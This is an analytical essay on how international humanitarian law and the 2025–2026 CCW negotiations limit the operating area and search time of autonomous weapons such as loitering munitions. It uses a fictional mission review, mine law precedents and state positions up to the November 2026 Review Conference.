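The reviewers approve the fictional mission but reduce its area to the north-east quarter and its time to 20 minutes. The approval includes the exclusion zones and the list of voiding events. The tracks justify the smaller area, and the traffic count supports 20 minutes but not 30.

Suppose a neighbouring battalion asks to search an evacuated strip of farmland for two hours. Scouts found no sign of people in the houses that morning, and expect about five civilian vehicles. The reviewers approve the request as submitted, because the expected traffic is a tenth of the limit and the information is recent.

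Another battalion wants to search a square like the fictional one but does not know which part the tanks are in. Searching the whole square for 20 minutes would put about 100 civilian vehicles within the weapon's reach, and searching each quarter in turn would put 150 within reach. The reviewers refuse the mission because no version of it would stay within the limit and still have a reasonable chance of finding the tanks. The battalion can ask again when its scouts know more.

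### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected or the civilian harm would be excessive. It does not specify who must do this, so it presumably binds anyone able to stop the attack, including the munition's operator.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to stop unlawful attacks requires somebody to watch the weapon after activation. Some argue that the duty arises only when somebody learns that something is wrong, so an attacker who has no link to the weapon has nothing to act on. Others argue that the duty would mean little if attackers could escape it by not monitoring the weapon. Sari notes that Boulanin and colleagues, writing in 2021, left open whether the commander's assessment must be kept current after activation.

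Armies routinely and lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can call back, which counts against a strict requirement of supervision. But a shell lands within a minute or two, before much is likely to change, while the fictional munition may search for much longer. The longer a weapon is active, the stronger the case that the attacker has to keep watching.

The ICRC wants weapons designed so that a user can monitor the circumstances and deactivate them in time. Where a user cannot intervene, it instead requires an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. These features limit how long the danger lasts, but they don't protect civilians who enter the area while the weapon is still active.

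The United States denies that the law already contains a general requirement of human control. When Austria suggested in Geneva that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was close to an existing rule, the US delegation replied that no such rule exists in treaty or custom, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. That is a fair point about the phrase, but the duty to cancel or suspend an attack is an existing rule, and it must require something of people who can still stop a weapon.

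Those who want supervision disagree on how much. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, who surveyed the proposals. Some would require "sufficient time" to intervene, others the ability to intervene "at any point in time", and the strictest would require direct control "at all times". The approved fictional mission might meet the first standard while the link works, although the 20-second dive leaves little time to think. It fails the second, because the munition may search for three minutes without a link. The strictest standard would rule out almost any use of the weapon's autonomy.

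The most convincing reading is that the attacker must keep the ability to intervene where this is feasible, and that feasibility includes the choice of weapon. A commander who expects jamming therefore cannot count the operator's ability to stop the strike as a reliable precaution. To address this, the reviewers can assess the mission both with and without a link. If the mission is lawful only with a link, the munition has to stop searching as soon as the link drops. If it would remain lawful for three minutes without one, the munition may keep searching for that long.

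### Many missions at once

If the brigade flew 40 missions a day like the approved one and each review took 20 minutes, a single legal adviser would need more than 13 hours a day to review them. The adviser could instead issue a standard approval for a type of mission, with fixed limits on area, time, weather and traffic. Crews would show that each launch meets those limits, and only exceptions would go back to the adviser. Standard approvals can encourage crews to fill in the form without checking the limits, so someone should compare a random sample of launches with the mission logs. Geneva Call recommends detailed logs for every deployment, which would make this possible.

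Reviewing each mission separately also hides the total risk. At 37.5 civilian vehicles per mission and one error in 1,000, the brigade should expect up to 1.5 false matches a day, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 78%. A commander could therefore reasonably judge a wrongful strike unlikely on each mission, even though the brigade could not reach that conclusion for the whole day. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, not only in individual attacks, so headquarters has good reason to set a daily limit as well.

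Otherwise a battalion could also get around the refusal of a search of the whole square by submitting a separate request for each quarter. Each request would fall within the limit of 51 vehicles, but together the four would bring 150 vehicles within reach.

Overlapping search areas cause a different problem. Suppose two munitions search the same quarter and the first destroys a tank at 12:05. The wreck still matches the target profile, so at 12:12 the second munition dives on it while medics, who have special legal protection, are treating the crew. Headquarters could keep the search areas apart or instruct the second munition to avoid the area around any earlier strike, but it could not send that instruction to a munition that had lost its communications link.

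### When there is no time for a review

In another of the compendium's scenarios, fast drones are flying low towards an airbase, and the defenders cannot tell whether they are armed. If radar detects a drone 40 km away flying at 400 km/h, the defenders have six minutes before it arrives. No adviser can review a mission in that time, so the legal review has to happen before the commander switches on the autonomous mode. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask where the defenders should engage the drones, and what debris or a failed interception would do to people on the ground. The commander can settle much of this in advance, for example by mapping the directions in which debris would fall on open land. The standing approval should expire when the facts it relies on change, for instance when civilian flights resume.

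Loss of communications is harder to plan for when it affects a large attack. In the scenario of forces massing on a border, tanks, artillery and command posts are spread over 30 to 40 km, among villages and farms. In the adverse variant, fog and smoke degrade the sensors, electronic warfare disrupts data links, and enemy air defences limit supervision. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how far the planners should have expected the fog and smoke. Reviewers should ask the same about the lost links. If the planners expected to lose contact, reviewers have to judge the mission as one that nobody can stop.

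The questions attached to the city and airbase scenarios are mostly about what the weapon can detect and how its makers programmed it to react. None covers how large the operating area may be or how long the weapon may search. A reviewer who relied on the compendium for the fictional mission would have to add both questions, because the weapon was the same in all three requests and the reviewers' decisions depended on the area, the time and the traffic.

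## International rules that limit where such weapons may operate

No treaty sets a maximum operating area or search time for autonomous weapons in general, so the fictional brigade's reviewers chose the north-east quarter and the 20 minutes themselves. States have agreed detailed limits of this kind only for mines. The Geneva drafts on newer weapons also use the idea of a perimeter, but differently from the law on mines.

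### Fences, moorings and the mine ban

Article 5 of the CCW's Amended Protocol II covers anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand or machine. If the mines don't destroy and deactivate themselves, an army may use them only inside a marked perimeter. Soldiers must monitor the area, and a fence or other barrier must keep civilians out. The army must also clear the mines before it leaves, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. The army is excused from these duties if the enemy takes the area by force and makes compliance impossible.

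The article sets no maximum size, so a lawful minefield can be 100 m or 50 km long. The fence is meant to keep civilians out, as roadblocks would in the fictional square. If it works, the commander does not have to forecast civilian traffic.

States did agree on numerical time limits. Soldiers may use Claymore-type mines, which fire fragments in one direction, without a fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and keep civilians out. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Engineers can test a self-destruct timer anywhere, but the danger from a minefield of a given size depends on its location.

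One rule in the protocol depends on the type of place. In a town or village where ground forces are not fighting or about to fight, Article 7 allows booby traps and similar devices only if they are on or close to a military objective, or if measures such as sentries, warnings or fences protect civilians.

Older limits apply at sea, where the Hague convention of 1907 requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and an unanchored one to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The cable fixes the anchored mine's operating area, and a mine that leaves that area must become harmless. The Pentagon directive's requirement to break off an engagement follows much the same principle.

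The convention also requires a navy that stops monitoring its anchored mines to notify shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. It covers only contact mines, although navies now use mines that react to sound or magnetism. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on the convention's principles when it ruled against the United States for mining Nicaraguan ports without warning shipping.

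On land, marked perimeters often failed because armies and armed groups laid mines without marking them and front lines moved. Mines went on killing people for decades. In 1997 most states therefore stopped trying to limit where anti-personnel mines could be used and banned them in the Ottawa Convention. Its parties must still mark, monitor and fence existing minefields until they have cleared them. The ban covers only mines that a person sets off, so mines designed for vehicles stayed lawful, subject to the CCW's restrictions. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the convention, citing the threat from Russia.

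The history supports the ICRC's proposal to treat people and vehicles separately, banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others. The ICRC repeated the proposal in an August 2026 paper, using the Ottawa Convention's wording to define the ban, which would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

### Why nobody can fence a loitering munition

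The fictional square has a perimeter of 40 km and enemy tanks are driving around inside it, so the commander's side could not fence it. A minefield remains useful when the enemy can see warning signs, because the enemy has to go around it. But this munition is meant to destroy tanks, and if there were signs, the crews would wait two hours.

The perimeter in mine law protects civilians because they can see it. The perimeter of a mobile weapon is a set of coordinates in its computer, which civilians cannot see and an enemy can shift by spoofing the satellite signal. A rule that only requires a perimeter therefore protects civilians much less from weapons in the air than from mines on the ground, even if the treaties use the same word for both.

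Other differences make mobile weapons less dangerous than mines. Most of the harm that led to the mine ban came from mines that stayed in the ground after the fighting, while the munition is gone within two hours unless its self-destruct mechanism fails. The munition also compares each vehicle with a target profile and spares nearly all civilian ones, whereas a simple anti-vehicle mine can destroy a bus as readily as a tank. That perimeters failed for mines is therefore weak evidence that limits on area would fail for a weapon that searches for 20 minutes.

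Naval mines are the closer comparison. Navies already publish danger zones, which merchant ships can avoid. A commander sending a weapon to search 100 km by 100 km of sea could also publish the area without losing much military advantage, because an enemy warship usually knows that the other side is looking for it.

### The draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts worked from a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dealt with operating area in three provisions.

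The first provision prohibited using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of use. The second concerned human judgement and control, which the draft described as necessary to comply with the law. States "should" ensure it through several measures, including limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Under the third, states "should" also limit the weapon's operation to a "defined perimeter" and its use to "military objects" to reduce the likely harm to civilians.

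These provisions would have had very different effects on the fictional mission. The original request, for two hours over the whole 10 km square, specified a target type, a duration, an area and a single strike, so it had everything on the second list as well as a defined perimeter. So did the other battalion's request, which the reviewers refused. A circle with a radius of 100 km, the Mini Harpy's full range, would also count as a defined perimeter. The perimeter clause requires a boundary but, apart from the general aim of reducing harm to civilians, includes no test of whether that boundary is in the right place.

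Because the prohibition refers to the circumstances of use, the commander has to ask whether anyone could anticipate what the munition would do among 350 civilian vehicles. But the prohibition mostly restates what the ICRC and many lawyers already derive from the rules on indiscriminate attacks, and it does not specify how well the commander must be able to anticipate the effects.

So the draft used its weakest wording for limits on area and kept its strictest for other rules. This was probably deliberate, since diplomats from states with very different views can agree to prohibit what they already regard as unlawful.

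### From the July draft to the final report

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the Group's final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, welcomed the draft as a strong basis for negotiating a treaty. The draft still contained the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, and a separate requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

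The December draft listed five measures for exercising human control, and the later July draft listed four. The ICRC objected that the restriction to military objectives by nature, previously in the perimeter clause, was gone, but it did not mention the perimeter itself. The drafters either removed the whole clause or moved the perimeter into the measure on duration and scope.

The ICRC asked the Group to restore the restriction on targets but did not ask for the perimeter. That is a sensible priority, because even with a perimeter the commander would still have to forecast how the vehicles inside it would be used.

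The Group settled the final wording in its last week. On 3 September, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), In den Bosch presented a revised text that left out a paragraph Austria's delegate described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He could not find an acceptable verb, so he left the subject to future negotiations.

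He also told delegates that one of the measures on control essentially repeated the language of the Group's 2023 report, with clarifications to make it workable. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2023 report recommended that states limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The area limit therefore most likely remained as one item in a list of measures.

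The Group adopted the report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus, officially on 4 September, although the talks ran into the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version lost, including references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited presumably survived, because it is not on that list or among the main changes the chair named on 3 September.

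If so, the commander must still be able to anticipate the munition's effects, but the text no longer expressly requires the munition to be predictable. This weakens the text, though less than it appears to. Presenting the report later that month, In den Bosch said its safeguards rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to another United Nations transcript. That requirement covers much of what testers would do anyway. But a state that fields a weapon without adequate tests could now more easily deny that it had ignored an agreed standard.

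### "Must", "should" and the definition

Even the strongest verbs in the text have little force, as statements made just before its adoption show. Türkiye's delegate listed several paragraphs that used "must" and said, according to a United Nations transcript, that his country reads the word as reflecting only existing obligations and binding each state only to the extent of its own. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept through this text any rule that it has not already accepted elsewhere.

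The delegate's list was not meant to be complete, but it did not include the paragraph with the measures on control, so the limits on duration and scope probably remained a "should", as in December. The difference between "should" and "must" matters less than it would in a treaty, because the report is not binding. A "must" in the report is still good evidence of what 128 states could accept in one night's meeting, and a later treaty could build on it. A commander would not break the law merely by ignoring the report, but might break the rules on attack that it restates.

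The definition affects which weapons any limit on area would cover. Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the Group's understanding that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The phrase does not include a class of targets from which the weapon makes its own selection. Weapons sent against a specific group apparently fall outside the definition.

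In Just Security's example of scattered tanks, a future rule on area might not apply if the drones attack only the tanks that reconnaissance found, because people have chosen the group. The rule would apply if the drones strike any tank nearby, because they are then choosing targets within a class. But two tanks of the same model look alike to a drone, so the difference may exist only in the orders. An army that wanted to avoid a limit on area could describe its target as a formation and let the drones search widely for it.

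### Who wants a rule on area

The ICRC wants limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons operate because it thinks people cannot otherwise judge the strikes beforehand. In March 2026 it told the Group that the treaty text should explain how existing rules apply to these weapons and add specific measures (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

Austria, one of the states pressing hardest for binding rules, argues that without a common text each state will interpret the law for itself. This is a good argument for a rule on area in particular, because the law on attacks contains no measure of area and each state currently uses its own. Switzerland supports the two-tier approach, under which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Limits on area belong in the second tier.

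The campaign groups want a treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). These groups want limits on operating area in addition to a ban.

The United States and Russia both consider existing law sufficient (Al-Monitor, 2026), but they object to different things. In March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella writes that many delegations rejected the proposal as inadequate.

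The two phrases would have different consequences for a commander choosing an area. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect the weapon, by setting limits that hold or by stopping it. "Judgement and care" describe what the commander thinks and does, and could end at activation. "Good faith" also sounds more lenient than the standard in Galić, which is based on what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected. A commander who honestly believed the whole square was safe, without looking into the software's trouble with harvesters, would fail the Galić test but might pass the American one, depending on how states interpret "care".

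In September the American delegate described his remaining concern as technical. He said the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear where it goes beyond the law. By this standard a limit on geographical scope has to be a recommendation, because no general rule on attacks mentions one. The United States can accept such a limit in practice, since its own directive already requires weapons to stay within an area consistent with the commander's intentions, but it resists making the limit an international obligation.

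Pakistan had answered this kind of argument in March, when it told the Group that safeguards should be judged by whether they suit the problems of this century, not by whether their words already appear in the law of armed conflict. That is right about what a new treaty may contain, but it does not support the claim that the limits already bind every state.

Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide on its forms and methods. It told the Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Its position rules out a treaty that prescribes perimeters or search times, because these are forms of control, even if Russian commanders set such limits themselves. Some autonomous weapons may reduce harm in some places, which is a reason to use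 them there but doesn't weigh against restricting where they operate.

Türkiye denies that references to control require a person to direct the weapon constantly in every phase. It reads the measure on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. Self-protection complicates any rule on area. A drone that fires back at an air-defence radar on its way to the operating area strikes outside the area the commander studied, unless the commander treated the route as part of the operating area and examined what lies along it.

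Türkiye also insisted that the report not restrict research, development or industry. The country has an arms industry to protect, including the maker of the Kargu-2.

### One limit for sea, desert and town

Suppose a treaty capped the operating area at 25 square kilometres, the size of the quarter the fictional reviewers approved. It would forbid searching 10,000 square kilometres of open sea for an enemy warship, even though the chance of a false match with a merchant ship was about 1%. But it would allow a search among 75,000 people in a town with 3,000 residents per square kilometre. Lowering the cap to suit the town would forbid nearly every use elsewhere, and raising it enough to allow the search at sea would leave nobody on land protected.

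A single numerical limit therefore cannot work, and supporters of limits would be unwise to ask for one. The drafts have never contained one, but their open wording is too loose because it leaves each state to judge the scope for itself. Moyes expects operating areas to grow as a result.

A treaty could set different limits for different surroundings, as Amended Protocol II does with its special rule for booby traps in towns. It might require a person to watch any weapon used in a town until the strike, but let the commander decide the operating area at sea. Some places would be hard to classify, since a harbour is both sea and town, and a quiet road can fill with people fleeing. Lawyers would argue about the categories, but they already argue about what counts as a concentration of civilians in the rule on area bombardment, and states have kept that rule.

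A treaty could also borrow from mine law, which requires armies to record where they lay mines so that somebody can clear them later. The treaty could require a commander to record the perimeter, the search period and the expected civilian traffic before activating an autonomous weapon, and to keep the record for investigators. The commanders of the 10,000-square-kilometre search and the one-block search could both comply. A commander who had never counted the traffic would have to invent a figure or leave a blank, and either would be evidence against them later. A state could still keep its records secret, so such a duty would help mostly in states that investigate their own forces.

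States could also set numerical limits on the weapon itself, as they did for scattered mines with the figures of 30 days and one in 1,000. They could limit how long a weapon may search without a satellite signal, or how often its self-destruct mechanism may fail. These limits need not vary between sea and town as much as a limit on area would.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The final report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 halfway through the conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding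 agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

The CCW, whose conference ended on 21 November, decides by consensus. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, and the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Anews reports that a binding protocol is one option.

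Accounts differ on which countries stood in the way. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, describes Russia as leading the opposition and stalling from the first day, while American delegates looked for a compromise. A Swiss report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents of a mandate for binding rules. The accounts are compatible if the United States opposed a treaty but wanted the talks to continue.

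The positions of the European states are harder to establish. Antena 3 writes that European and NATO states were ready for a new protocol, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Perhaps they would accept a protocol if others did, but not want to press for one.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She stressed that states could still agree on a binding instrument. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

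The mandate does not settle whether a new instrument will limit operating area. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. If the experts start from the September report, they will be building on a short recommendation on duration and scope. The same consensus rule will apply in 2028, so Russia or any other party will be able to block a stricter recommendation.

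States that want stricter limits could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They signed the Ottawa Convention on mines only 19 months after the CCW adopted its rules on marked perimeters, and a convention on cluster munitions in 2008. A new treaty of this kind could contain limits on area that no consensus body would accept, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and they are among the states most able to send autonomous weapons over large areas.
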